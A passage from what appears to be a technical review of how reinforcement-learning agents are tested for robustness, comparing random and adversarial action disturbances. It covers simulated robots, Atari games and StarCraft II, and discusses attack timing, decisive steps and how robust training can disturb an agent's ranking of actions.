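The scores are less reliable than they look. The table reports "average best" scores without defining the term. If "best" means the best point each agent reached during training, the three scores in each row may come from different versions of the same agent. Pan and colleagues also don't report error bars or the number of training runs, so the difference between −2.0 and −2.1 is not meaningful, although the difference between −2.0 and −0.1 is harder to dismiss.

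They also don't say whether each agent faced a new adversary in the test. If the last agent faced the adversary it had trained with, part of its near-perfect score may come from familiarity. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) avoids this problem by freezing each trained agent and then training an adversary against it.

### Robots with a constant fault

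Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, ran the same three-way comparison on simulated legged robots, but with a different kind of disturbance. They multiplied the command $a_i$ to each joint motor by a constant,

$$\tilde a_i = (1+\delta_i)\,a_i,$$

and kept the values $\delta_i$ fixed for a whole episode. Each value lay between −0.3 and 0.3 for two of the robots and between −0.5 and 0.5 for the third, the four-legged Ant. In the random test they drew the values uniformly from this range. In the adversarial test they searched for harmful values with differential evolution, a method that keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly combines and selects the most damaging ones.

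Ayabe and colleagues began all but one of their policies with offline training, in which the agent learns from recorded steps without acting itself. The offline method penalised any departure from the recorded actions, and the recordings contained no disturbed steps, so the agent had little chance to learn to cope with a faulty motor. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of the offline policy for a million steps with no disturbance, random disturbances or adversarial ones. For comparison, they trained the remaining policy from scratch under adversarial disturbances. Scores are on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert.

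| Robot and test | Offline only | From scratch, adversarial | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, random | Fine-tuned, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, clean | 111.1 | 80.9 | 88.5 | 102.5 | 84.3 |
| Hopper, random | 62.9 | 77.2 | 78.5 | 95.8 | 89.3 |
| Hopper, adversarial | 13.7 | 57.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah, clean | 96.6 | 34.2 | 92.7 | 93.7 | 89.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 75.0 | 30.5 | 73.4 | 82.7 | 73.8 |
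| HalfCheetah, adversarial | 12.1 | 27.6 | 41.0 | 51.7 | 55.3 |
| Ant, clean | 119.9 | 34.4 | 127.7 | 134.2 | 130.0 |
| Ant, random | 86.6 | 31.8 | 103.4 | 104.6 | 99.6 |
| Ant, adversarial | −21.0 | 24.0 | 32.9 | 56.2 | 91.6 |

The offline policies lost two to four times as much to adversarial faults as to random ones. After adversarial fine-tuning, the gap between the two tests shrank to 6 points on Hopper and 8 on Ant, but was still 18 on HalfCheetah.

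Ayabe and colleagues conclude that robustness is strongest when the fine-tuning matches the test. On all three robots, random fine-tuning gave the best score in the random test and adversarial fine-tuning gave the best score in the adversarial test. But clean fine-tuning never gave the best score in the clean test. After adversarial fine-tuning, Hopper scored higher with random faults (89.3) than without them (84.3), presumably because it had adapted to faulty motors.

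A policy can also lose little because its score was low to begin with. On HalfCheetah, the policy trained from scratch lost 6.6 points to adversarial faults, while the policy fine-tuned without disturbances lost 51.7. The fine-tuned policy still scored higher under those faults.

These tests disturb every step slightly, whereas a forced-action test replaces a few actions completely. A motor that delivers 70% of its commanded torque never pushes the wrong way, and an agent can compensate by commanding more torque. It can't do this when an action is replaced, so it can only stay away from dangerous states beforehand or recover afterwards. Training may therefore close the gap more easily for constant faults than for forced actions.

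The adversarial scores may also overstate how robust the fine-tuned policies are. Ayabe and colleagues generated new faults for the test but aimed them at the original offline policy, so faults aimed at each fine-tuned policy might have done more damage. They also treated 500 episodes from five training runs as one sample, so their standard errors, mostly below 2 points, probably understate the variation between runs.

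A further comparison replaced the constant fault with an attack that chose new multipliers at every step, within the same limits, using gradient descent on a learned estimate of the action's value. A perfect attack of this kind would do at least as much damage as the constant fault, because it could choose the same multipliers every time. But the offline Ant policy scored 72.1 under the step-by-step attack and −21.0 under the constant fault, so the step-by-step attack missed most of the possible damage.

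Fine-tuning against one adversary didn't reliably protect against the other, either. After three million steps of fine-tuning against constant faults, the Ant agent scored 118.5 under constant faults but 49.6 under the step-by-step attack, which was worse than before fine-tuning. When it was fine-tuned against the step-by-step attack instead, it scored 103.1 under constant faults and 97.1 under the step-by-step attack.

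### Size, direction and foresight

An adversary can do more damage than random noise just because its disturbances are larger. A disturbance drawn uniformly between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ has an average size of $\epsilon/2$, while an adversary can use the full $\epsilon$ at every step. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* separates the effect of size from the effect of direction with a test that adds disturbances of the maximum size but picks their signs at random.

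The table shows how many points agents trained with TD3, a common method for continuous actions, lost under each disturbance. The one-step attack lowers the ordinary action value as much as possible, and the planned attack assumes that interference will continue.

| Robot | Clean score | Uniform random | Full-size random | One-step attack | Planned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 | 101 | 892 | 2,113 | 4,829 |
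| Walker2d | 3,953 | 28 | 372 | 2,015 | 3,213 |
| Hopper | 3,155 | 1,010 | 1,021 | 2,045 | 2,534 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 | 760 | 2,084 | 3,761 | 6,804 |

The size of the disturbances accounts for part of the difference. Full-size disturbances in random directions caused between 12% and 40% of the planned attack's damage. Choosing the direction increased the damage on every robot, and so did planning ahead.

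Losses from planned actions range from 2.5 times those from uniform random actions on Hopper to more than 100 times on the two-legged Walker2d. The Walker2d ratio is unreliable because the random loss was only 28 points, while the standard errors of the scores are above 300.

Comparing how large each disturbance must be to do the same damage gives a more stable result. For Walker2d, the planned attack lowered the score by 1,461 points with a limit of 0.1, where a motor's full range runs from −1 to 1. Full-size random disturbances needed a limit of about 0.3 to do as much damage. Uniform random disturbances lowered the score by only 488 points at 0.4, so a uniform random test at four times the strength would still have understated the damage from the weakest planned attack.

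Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared a short-sighted attacker with a look-ahead attacker, giving both the same fixed budget. In their main experiment, an agent landed a simulated spacecraft while an attacker added disturbances to its engine commands. The short-sighted attacker spent an equal share of the budget at each step to lower the estimated value of that step's action. The look-ahead attacker could divide the budget unevenly over the next 5 or 10 steps.

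To do this, it copied the environment and simulated the agent's upcoming actions. It calculated a harmful disturbance for each simulated step, scaled the whole sequence to fit the budget, and applied only the first disturbance. It then repeated the process with the remaining budget and steps. A third attacker added random disturbances within the same per-step limit as the short-sighted attacker.

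With a budget of 3 units over five steps, only the look-ahead attack clearly lowered the agent's score. At 5 units, the short-sighted attack also visibly lowered it, but the look-ahead attack did much more damage. Spreading the same budget over ten steps generally weakened the attacks. The advantage of looking ahead shrank at large budgets, where both attacks approached the most damage they could do.

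The attack could do damage without causing a crash. In one attacked episode, the lander touched down, then took off again and hovered, burning fuel until the episode ended. By then the attack had stopped disturbing the sideways engines and was using its budget on the vertical one.

Lee and colleagues found the same general order on a two-legged walker and three other simulated robots. Each distribution in the lander comparison comes from ten episodes, so the order of the attacks is better established than the size of the differences. A tester who used only the short-sighted attack at the lowest budget might have concluded that worst and random disturbances were about equally harmless to the lander agent.

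The quality of the adversary also matters when it replaces discrete actions outright. In the poker experiment in *When Actions Disappear*, a learned adversary lowered the player's score by 0.22 per hand, and a simpler adversary with a fixed probability of interfering lowered it by 0.07. The smaller loss is no larger than the margin of error on the player's score without an adversary.

### Does preparing for one test help with the other?

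Training against worst actions often helps an agent under random actions, and training on random actions sometimes helps against worst actions. Liu and colleagues tested this on cliff walking and on a cart that balances a pole. They trained one agent to expect worst actions on 20% of steps and another to expect no interference. At test time they replaced each action with probability $p$, choosing the replacement either at random or by a fixed adversarial rule, and averaged the results over 100 episodes. Overall, the agent trained to expect worst actions earned much more reward.

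The adversary was simple, though. In the grid task it always stepped down towards the cliff, and in the cart task it always pushed left with a force of 0.5 newtons. A step down helps the agent when it is in the column above the goal. The experiment is therefore better evidence about random forcing than about the worst possible forcing.

A larger experiment with replaced actions used the strategy game *StarCraft II*. A team of three to ten units, each controlled by a separate agent, fought a scripted enemy. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced an attack that first forces one randomly chosen unit to take the action with the lowest value under the team's learned value function. Over the next three steps, the attack does the same to the teammates whose action values shift most in response. On most maps, it could occur once or twice per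 battle, at moments chosen to do the most damage.

The random attack picked its steps, units and actions at random. A third attack used adversaries produced by an evolutionary method, each targeting a single unit. The table gives win rates averaged over six maps.

| Training | Clean | Random | Evolved | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random attack | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
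| Adversary fitted to the team | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
| Several such adversaries | 94.7% | 86.0% | 81.5% | 58.5% |
| Penalty for sensitivity to disturbances | 99.1% | 82.7% | 76.0% | 50.5% |
| Evolved adversaries | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Wolfpack attack | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

Training with random attacks raised the win rate under the Wolfpack attack from 39.4% to 63.5%, a larger gain than any other defence achieved except training on the Wolfpack attack itself. Training against a single fitted adversary also helped against the Wolfpack attack, but it left the win rate under random attacks roughly unchanged.

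The team that trained against the Wolfpack attack did best in every column. It beat the team trained on random attacks at the random test, which contradicts Ayabe and colleagues' finding that matched training works best. The difference may lie in what the agents had to learn. In one battle, units that were free to act moved up to protect teammates under attack, which helps no matter which action the attacker forces. By contrast, commanding extra torque helps with a weak motor but makes things worse with one that is too strong.

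The fall from 78.6% to 39.4% doesn't isolate the effect of which actions are forced, because the Wolfpack attack can hit several units at once and may force more actions than the random attack. Another reason for caution about the size of the gap is that the best defence and the strongest attack come from the same paper and were designed to match. However, the test attackers were trained from separate seeds, so the team was not facing the same attacker it had practised against.

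For robots with continuous actions, *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* proposes a way to train for a planned attack without training an adversary. Alongside the usual action values, the agent learns the ones that the planned attack uses, with the target

$$y_{\text{adv}} = r + \gamma \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} Q_{\text{adv}}(s', \pi(s') + \delta).$$

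The policy then maximises a weighted average of the ordinary value and the value under attack, each with a weight of about one half. With TD3, the two objectives sometimes call for opposite changes to the policy. When they do, the method removes from each change the part that works against the other.

Agents trained this way had the highest average score on all four robots in the table above, with and without disturbances. Ant's score under the planned attack rose from 719 to 2,853, and its clean score rose from 5,548 to 6,228. But the gap between the tests remained wide. The planned attack still cut Ant's score by 54% and each other robot's by about three quarters, while uniform random disturbances cut scores by less than 10%. On HalfCheetah, the loss under the planned attack even grew from 70% to 73% with the new method, because the clean score rose by a larger percentage than the score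 under attack.

Training with random noise had less consistent effects. With TD3, it lowered Ant's score under random disturbances from 5,447 to 4,766 but raised it under the planned attack from 719 to 2,130. With another learning method, PPO, noise training slightly raised Walker2d's score under random disturbances but lowered it under the planned attack from 1,319 to 899. Only Ant's gain under the planned attack is at least two standard errors, so the other changes could be due to chance.

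The same study also trained agents with Tessler and colleagues' two adversarial methods and got much worse results than the original paper reported. In clean runs, the better of the two methods scored only 705 on Ant, but 2,865 on Hopper, close to standard TD3. The study used the original paper's recommended settings, so this may be another case of settings tuned on Hopper not suiting other robots. For each test, the study reports the higher of the two methods' scores, so a single row may combine results from two different agents.

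Robustness may also not carry over between strengths of the same attack. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained at one fixed attack strength did well at that strength but poorly against much weaker or stronger attacks. Varying the strength during training widened the range of attacks they could handle. Ayabe and colleagues varied how often disturbances occurred, raising the share of disturbed episodes when the policy improved and lowering it when performance fell. After three million steps, Ant scored 130.8 in clean runs and 118.5 under adversarial faults. A schedule that raised the share regardless of progress did almost as well on Ant, but under it Hopper's clean score fell from 95.1 to 76.5 between one and three million steps.

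### Do the two tests rank agents in the same order?

The studies measure losses in different units, such as penalty points, win rates and robot scores, so the losses can't be averaged or placed on one scale. The order of the agents can still be compared, so the table uses Spearman's rank correlation, calculated here from the published averages. It is 1 if the random and worst-case tests rank the agents identically, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order reverses the other.

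| Experiment | Agents | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Racing car, replaced actions | 6 | 0.94 |
| *StarCraft II*, replaced actions, Wolfpack attack | 7 | 0.89 |
| Hopper, constant faults | 5 | 0.80 |
| Ant, constant faults | 5 | 0.60 |
| HalfCheetah, constant faults | 5 | 0.20 |
| Hopper, added disturbances, planned attack | 5 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah, added disturbances, planned attack | 5 | 0.70 |
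| Ant, added disturbances, planned attack | 5 | 0.60 |
| Walker2d, added disturbances, planned attack | 5 | 0.30 |

The last four rows cover the TD3-based agents, including a version of the new method that doesn't resolve conflicts between its two objectives.

The correlations are all positive, so a random test gives some information about which agents will cope better with an adversary. Average agreement is highest in the two experiments that replaced actions outright. But each correlation is based on only five to seven agents, some of them nearly tied, and swapping two adjacent agents in a ranking of five lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9.

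The low values have identifiable causes. On HalfCheetah with constant faults, the offline policy came second in the random test and last in the adversarial one, falling from 75.0 to 12.1. On Walker2d, four of the five agents scored between 1,064 and 1,172 under the planned attack, with standard errors above 200, so their order is mostly noise.

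## How much depends on which steps are forced?

In a game with a few decisive moments, the damage can depend almost entirely on which steps the tester forces. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from *Pong*, in which the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. At step 25 of one episode, the ball was far from the paddle, and interfering with the agent made no difference to the score. At step 84, the ball was about to arrive, and the same kind of interference made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball.

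### Measuring how much a state matters

Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, define the importance of a state as the difference between its highest and lowest action values:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

Torrey and Taylor credit the measure to an earlier researcher, Clouse, who used it to gauge a learner's confidence. They used it to decide when a trained agent should advise a beginner if it can give advice only a limited number of times. In *Pac-Man*, where some moves lose the game and others hardly matter, importance peaked periodically during an episode. It also rose and fell in Mountain Car, where a weak car rocks back and forth to climb a hill and no single move wins or loses.

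In the earlier example of the ship under fire, the state's importance is 8 by true value and 7.2 by the agent's estimates. If the agent's own choice is the best action, importance by true value equals the loss from forcing the worst action once and then letting the agent choose all later actions.

Importance is a poorer guide to the loss from a random action. Taylor, Carboni and colleagues (2014), in *Reinforcement Learning Agents Providing Advice in Complex Video Games*, object that it ignores every action between the best and the worst. They propose using the variance of the action values instead, or their average distance from the mean. Neither solves the problem for a random-action test, as two invented states show:

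| | One bad action | One good action |
|---|---|---|
| Action values | 10, 10, 10, 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0 |
| Importance | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | 18.75 | 18.75 |
| Average distance from the mean | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Highest value minus average value | 2.5 | 7.5 |

Only the last row distinguishes the two states. It equals the expected loss from one uniformly random action if the agent would otherwise have chosen the best one. *Know your Trajectory* (2025) similarly argues that a state with several good actions is less critical than one where a single action is clearly better. The paper still starts from the highest value minus the lowest, but adjusts the result for how close the agent is to its goal.

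### How many of its own decisions does an agent need?

These measures require action values. In *Ranking Policy Decisions*, Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) rank states using only the results of many runs in which a default action replaces the agent's choice in some states. The default is either to repeat the previous action or to take a random one. The first time the agent visits a state in a run, there is a fixed chance, 20% in most environments, that the default will replace the agent's choice in that state for the rest of the run. They label each run a success or a failure based on its score. A state ranks high if runs tended to succeed when the agent made its own choice there and to fail when the default replaced it.

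They can't check such a ranking directly, so they use it to build simplified policies, in which the agent makes its own choices in the top-ranked states and takes the default action in all others. They then increase the number of states the agent controls until the policy recovers 90% of the agent's original score. In the Atari games, this percentage is measured with the score of random play as zero.

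The table gives the smallest share of states, and of steps, in which the agent had to choose its own action. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and in MiniGrid it crosses a small grid through a gap in a wall.

| Environment | Repeat previous: states | Repeat previous: steps | Random action: states | Random action: steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 31% | 22% | 41% | 61% |
| MiniGrid | 49% | 76% | 51% | 72% |
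| *Breakout* | 10% | 54% | 37% | 95% |
| *Pong* | 21% | 42% | 40% | 96% |
| *Phoenix* | 30% | 97% | 20% | 71% |
| *Space Invaders* | 30% | 93% | 51% | 95% |
| *Q\*bert* | 40% | 84% | Never reached 90% | Never reached 90% |

Forced-action tests count steps, so the share of steps an agent must control is more relevant than the share of states. The share of states makes the agents' decisions look more dispensable than they are. In *Breakout*, the agent needed to control only 10% of states, but it spent 54% of its steps in them. With repeated actions as the default, agents reached 90% of the original score in 17 of the 23 Atari games, but in 13 of those 17 they still had to make more than 80% of their decisions.

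The six games may have fallen short because the agent used the default action in any state that the ranking runs had not visited, rather than because they are unusually fragile. In *Boxing*, such states made up 75% of those the agent met.

The choice of default action made a large difference in some games. In *Pong*, the previous action could replace the policy's choice in 58% of steps with the loss of a tenth of the score, but random actions could replace it in only 4%. Pouget and colleagues describe the difference between the defaults as small, at most 10% in most games. Measured by share of steps, the difference was that small in only 7 of the 15 environments that reached 90% of the score with repeated actions and also have results for random ones. Three of the 15 never reached 90% with random actions, though *Phoenix* did better with random actions than with repeated ones.

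The random default is also harsher in one respect than drawing a new random action at each step. It picks one action for each state and keeps it, so an agent that returns to a state gets the same bad action again. In a random-action test, the second draw might let the agent escape.

The ranking did not always do better than a random order. In *Pong* with repeated actions as the default, the agent needed to control 42% of steps when the states were chosen by rank and 78% when they were chosen in random order. With random actions as the default, the random order did slightly better, requiring 89% of steps compared with 96% for the ranking. Pouget and colleagues also found that giving the agent back more decisions sometimes lowered its score, because one restored decision could lead it to states where it still had to follow the default.

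In CartPole, the highest-ranked states were those where the pole was close to falling, although it was upright most of the time. An agent with an average score of 200 and one with an average of 97 chose the same action in about 80% of the top tenth of states, compared with about 64% of states overall. Agents that differ widely in skill can therefore still agree in the states where mistakes do the most harm.

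### Attacks that wait for the right moment

Lin and colleagues turned the same idea into an attack. They altered the image the agent saw so that it would choose the action it normally ranked last, but only at steps where it strongly preferred one action to another. For an agent that outputs a probability $\pi(s,a)$ for each action, the attack strikes when

$$\max_a \pi(s,a) - \min_a \pi(s,a) \ge \beta,$$

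where a lower threshold $\beta$ means more frequent attacks. For a deep Q-network, they first converted the estimated values into probabilities.

On average across five Atari games, attacking 25% of steps did as much damage as attacking every step, so most of the attacks in the constant version were unnecessary. Lin and colleagues did not compare this with attacking a random quarter of steps, so their results don't show how much the timing contributed. Random timing at that rate can come close to the maximum damage. On the ten-step ledge described earlier, forcing the fatal action on a random 25% of steps kills the agent 94% of the time.

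*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives stronger evidence that timing matters. Its attack searches for the fewest moments that do the most damage, accounting for long-term effects. It needed one step in the racing simulator TORCS and two in *Pong* and *Breakout* to match the effect of Lin and colleagues' method, which used 25% of steps. In a 1,000-step episode, two steps would be a forcing rate of 0.2%. These attacks must also induce the agent to take the wrong action, so a tester who can force actions directly should find it at least as easy to do harm.

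The Wolfpack attack on *StarCraft II* teams, described in the previous section, also selects when to attack. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a planner to predict, for each of the next several steps, how much the team's estimated value would fall if an attack began then. The steps with the largest predicted falls get the highest probability of attack. A temperature setting controls how strongly the attack favours these steps, and at high temperatures the choice is close to random.

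A schedule that makes a test more severe can be bad for training. In September 2026, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* compared three adversaries during the training of a simulated walking robot. One attacked harder in high-risk states, such as when the robot's torso was low, one attacked more weakly in those states, and one ignored risk. Over five seeds, stronger attacks in high-risk states severely destabilised training and lowered the final score, while weaker attacks in those states gave the highest and steadiest returns. The paper's explanation is that a robot that keeps falling over has little chance to learn to walk.

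### Finding the steps that matter

To target decisive steps, a tester first has to identify them. A step's importance can be estimated almost instantly from the difference between the agent's highest and lowest action values or probabilities. Grushin and colleagues checked how well this estimate predicts the real loss from a burst of random actions and found a noisy relationship, with errors in both directions. In *Beamrider*, a shooting game, many moments with the highest predicted importance had a real loss close to zero. In *Pong*, one agent's network seemed to underestimate the importance of some moments, even though the agent won almost every point.

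The measure was still much better than chance at identifying dangerous steps. In *Beamrider*, 47% of the steps just before one agent lost were in the top 5% of all steps by predicted importance, and 22% were for another agent. If the measure were unrelated to danger, the figure would be about 5%. But forcing an action at a high-importance step does much harm only if the agent would otherwise have handled that step well. Here the agent was already about to lose through its own choices, so forcing an action might make little difference.

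Research on language-model agents uses almost the opposite signal. *CARL* (2025) treats a step as more critical when the agent is *less* certain which action to take, and trains only on actions from such steps. In its data, uncertainty was higher at high-criticality steps, with a medium-to-large difference. The signals may conflict because forcing a *Pong* agent off a move it is sure of does the most damage, while training helps most when an agent is unsure which action is best. A tester therefore can't assume that the steps marked as critical for training are the most damaging ones to force.

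Which steps are critical also depends on how large the mistakes are. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) study robots that learn by copying demonstrations, and define a state as critical if a *small* error in the action could ruin the task. They train an adversary that adds small disturbances to the robot's actions, and a network that estimates how likely the disturbed attempt is to fail. A state's criticality is how much that estimate rises when the adversary disturbs the demonstrated action.

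In a task where a robot picks up a hammer and drives in a nail, this measure peaked just before the grasp, as the gripper lined up with the handle. A slight misalignment there could make the robot drop the hammer. Measures based on the spread of action values, including the highest minus the average, missed this phase and peaked during contact. Ciftci and colleagues point out that those measures include arbitrary actions the robot would never take by mistake, and need accurate value estimates for all of them.

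They tested the measure by giving critical states more weight in training. Average success on four simulated tasks rose from 48.5% to 61.5%, while weighting states by the difference between the highest and average values gave 46.0%. On a real robot arm, success rose from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging a roll of tape on a hook, with 25 attempts per result. These gains are indirect evidence that the measure finds the right states. There was no gain in a peg-insertion task, where the original policy was apparently already accurate at the critical moments.

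If the tester has a complete model of the environment, the search can be exact. In *Test Where Decisions Matter*, Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024) rank each state by how much one decision there could change the best achievable probability of staying safe. They query the policy's actions in the highest-ranked states, fix those decisions in the model, and rank the remaining states again. In a grid with 196 states and a pool of lava, 33 queries were enough to classify every state as safe or unsafe under the policy. Without the ranking, the same classification required querying almost every state.

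This method forces no actions, so it finds the policy's own mistakes instead of measuring the harm done by imposed ones. It also takes a lot of computation in larger environments. For the Atari game *Skiing*, with about 2.2 million states, Pranger and colleagues grouped similar states and tested a fifth of each group. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five but could miss unsafe states.

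### When random steps miss the decisive ones

Most random-action tests choose their steps without regard to importance, and with few episodes they can easily miss the steps that matter. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps, 10 of which are decisive. The agent scores 1,000 in a clean run, loses everything if the tester forces any decisive step, and loses nothing if the tester forces any other step. At a forcing rate of 1%, the chance that an episode has no forced decisive step is

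$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.904,$$

and the chance that ten episodes in a row have none is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.366.$$

The expected performance drop, with a minimum score of 0, is therefore 0.096. But 37% of ten-episode tests measure a drop of exactly 0, 39% measure 0.1, and about a quarter measure 0.2 or more. When the result is 0, all ten scores are the same and the standard error is 0, so the test looks precise even though it never forced an action at a decisive step.

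A tester needs 30 episodes to have a 95% chance of forcing at least one decisive step, and about 950 to bring the standard error down to a tenth of the expected drop. The tester needs even more if only some actions are harmful. If one action in four is fatal at a decisive step and the tester draws actions uniformly at random, 78% of ten-episode tests will show no loss.

A tester who can identify the decisive steps can estimate the same average with far fewer runs. The method is to divide the steps of a clean run into groups by importance, force one step per run, and weight each group's average loss by its size. The earlier approximation for low forcing rates then becomes

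$$S_{\text{clean}} - S_{\text{forced}} \approx p \sum_g N_g\, \bar{\ell}_g,$$

where $N_g$ is the number of steps in group $g$ and $\bar{\ell}_g$ is the average loss from forcing one of them. In the example, the decisive group contributes $0.01 \times 10 \times 1{,}000 = 100$ points and the other group contributes nothing. The exact loss is 96 points, because an agent can lose everything only once.

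Ten runs per group would be enough here, since the loss doesn't vary within a group. But the estimate is accurate only if the steps are sorted correctly. If one decisive step is grouped with the ordinary ones, ten samples from that group will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be 90 points instead of 100. Grushin and colleagues guarded against such errors by choosing some moments uniformly at random and others to cover the whole range of predicted importance.

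Forcing actions at uniformly sampled steps estimates the average loss from mistakes whose timing doesn't depend on the state. Forcing them at targeted steps without the weights estimates the loss when mistakes come at the worst moments. In the example, targeting the ten decisive steps forces 1% of a full episode, the same rate as before, but the expected drop is 1 instead of 0.096.

Even an accurate average can hide how losses are spread across episodes. A delivery robot that always arrives a little late might lose a tenth of its score in every episode, while one that occasionally crashes might lose everything in one episode out of ten and nothing in the rest. Both have a mean loss of 0.1, but a tester can distinguish them by reporting the distribution of losses, including the share of episodes with no loss and the share with near-total loss. If no episode shows a loss, the reader also needs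 to know how many high-importance steps the tester forced, because the agent may be robust or the test may have missed those steps.

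## What does the drop measure when the agent's own values name the worst action?

When a tester forces the action an agent ranks last, the drop depends both on how much harm the available actions can do and on how well the agent's estimates identify the harmful ones. Let $\hat w$ be the action with the lowest estimated value in state $s$. Forcing it on a single step loses

$$\Delta(s,\hat w) = \max_b \Delta(s,b) - \Big[\max_b \Delta(s,b) - \Delta(s,\hat w)\Big].$$

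The first term is the loss from the truly worst action, and the bracket is the harm the tester misses by relying on the estimates. In the example of the ship under fire, the first term is 8 and the bracket is 2. The drop can therefore be small either because none of the agent's actions does much harm or because its estimates rank a harmless action last.

### Second-ranked and last-ranked actions in three games

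In 2021, Korkmaz compared a standard Atari agent with a robustly trained one. Both used double DQN, a variant of the deep Q-network designed to reduce overestimation of action values. Korkmaz forced each agent to take its second-ranked action in a growing fraction of states, and the standard agent's performance dropped less. In *BankHeist*, its drop stayed below about 0.55 even when most of its actions were forced.

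Korkmaz added last-ranked actions to that experiment in the 2026 paper, along with two newer robust training methods. The table gives the areas under the drop curves, with standard errors. In *RoadRunner* a bird flees a coyote along a road, and in *Freeway* a chicken crosses ten lanes of traffic.

| Game | Forced action | Standard training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BankHeist* | Second-ranked | 0.191 ± 0.04 | 0.449 ± 0.007 |
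| *BankHeist* | Last-ranked | 0.398 ± 0.011 | 0.311 ± 0.011 |
| *RoadRunner* | Second-ranked | 0.247 ± 0.009 | 0.414 ± 0.015 |
| *RoadRunner* | Last-ranked | 0.393 ± 0.002 | 0.345 ± 0.011 |
| *Freeway* | Second-ranked | 0.302 ± 0.007 | 0.351 ± 0.009 |
| *Freeway* | Last-ranked | 0.311 ± 0.010 | 0.241 ± 0.007 |

In all three games, the robust agents lose less from the action they rate worst than from the one they rate second-best, and the gap is between 3.7 and 11 times its standard error. A tester who ran only the last-ranked test would miss this and conclude that robust training makes agents sturdier, since the robust agents lose less on that test than non-robust agents in every game.

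The standard agents show the expected order clearly in *BankHeist* and *RoadRunner*. In *Freeway* the difference is only 0.009, less than its standard error of 0.012. The chicken can move up, move down or stand still, so when it should move up, the other two actions may be about equally bad. The agent's value estimates may also rank those two actions in the wrong order about half the time. The areas alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

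The table doesn't name the robust method, but it is presumably the state-adversarial one that the 2021 paper also tested. Korkmaz plots curves for the other two without giving areas. Agents trained with ORP, the method proposed in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), again lost more than standard agents from second-ranked actions and less from last-ranked ones. Korkmaz's *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning* reports the same contrast in *RoadRunner* for a method called RADIAL, but plots only the second-ranked action for it in *BankHeist*.

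### How robust training can disturb the ranking

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, introduced the state-adversarial method to protect agents from small changes to what they see. They add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$R(\theta) = \sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat s \in B(s)}\ \max_{a \ne a^*} \big[Q_\theta(\hat s,a) - Q_\theta(\hat s,a^*)\big],\ -c\Big\}.$$

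Here $a^*$ is the action the agent prefers in the true state $s$, and $B(s)$ is the set of altered observations that an attacker could show it. In the Atari experiments, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. The penalty is determined by the altered observation on which another action's value comes closest to that of $a^*$, or exceeds it by the most. It stops falling once the value of $a^*$ exceeds every other action's by at least $c$, a small positive constant, on every observation in $B(s)$.

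The method works as designed. In *BankHeist*, an attack on the observations reduced the standard agent's average score from 1,308 to 56, but the robust agent's only from 1,235 to 1,232.

But the penalty doesn't require the inferior actions to be in the right order. In each state, it raises the estimate for the preferred action and lowers the next-highest estimate. The action with that estimate is often a good alternative, and if its estimate falls far enough, it ranks below actions that are actually worse. The ordinary training loss moves the estimates back towards their true values, but only weakly for actions the agent seldom tries.

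This would explain the inversion, because good alternatives would sink towards the bottom of the ranking and worse actions would move up to second place. Forcing the last-ranked action would then do less harm. Games with many joystick combinations may be especially prone to this, because two nearly identical moves should have nearly identical values, but the penalty pushes those values apart.

Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues designed RADIAL to avoid penalising such harmless ties (*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, 2020). For each alternative action, they measure the overlap between its range of possible estimates under altered observations and the preferred action's range, and add a safety margin. They then multiply the result by the difference between the two actions' estimates on the true screen. If two actions look equally good, this difference is close to zero,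 so overlap between their ranges adds little penalty. This should preserve good alternatives better than the state-adversarial penalty does, so Korkmaz's *RoadRunner* result for RADIAL suggests that near-ties are not the whole explanation.

ORP differs even more from the mechanism described above because, as the supplement describes it, it has no term that pushes the preferred action's estimate away from the others'. It instead minimises the largest error in the estimates under altered observations, weighted by how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. Rarely chosen actions would then carry little weight, which might leave their estimates inaccurate. This could also produce a bad ranking, but Korkmaz's theorems about the penalty don't cover this cause.

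### A worked example with two states

Korkmaz uses an invented game with two states and three actions to prove that reordering is possible. Every action moves the agent to the other state. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the rewards in the first state are 0.01 for action 1, −0.90 for action 2 and −0.89 for action 3. In the second state, the rewards for actions 1 and 2 are swapped.

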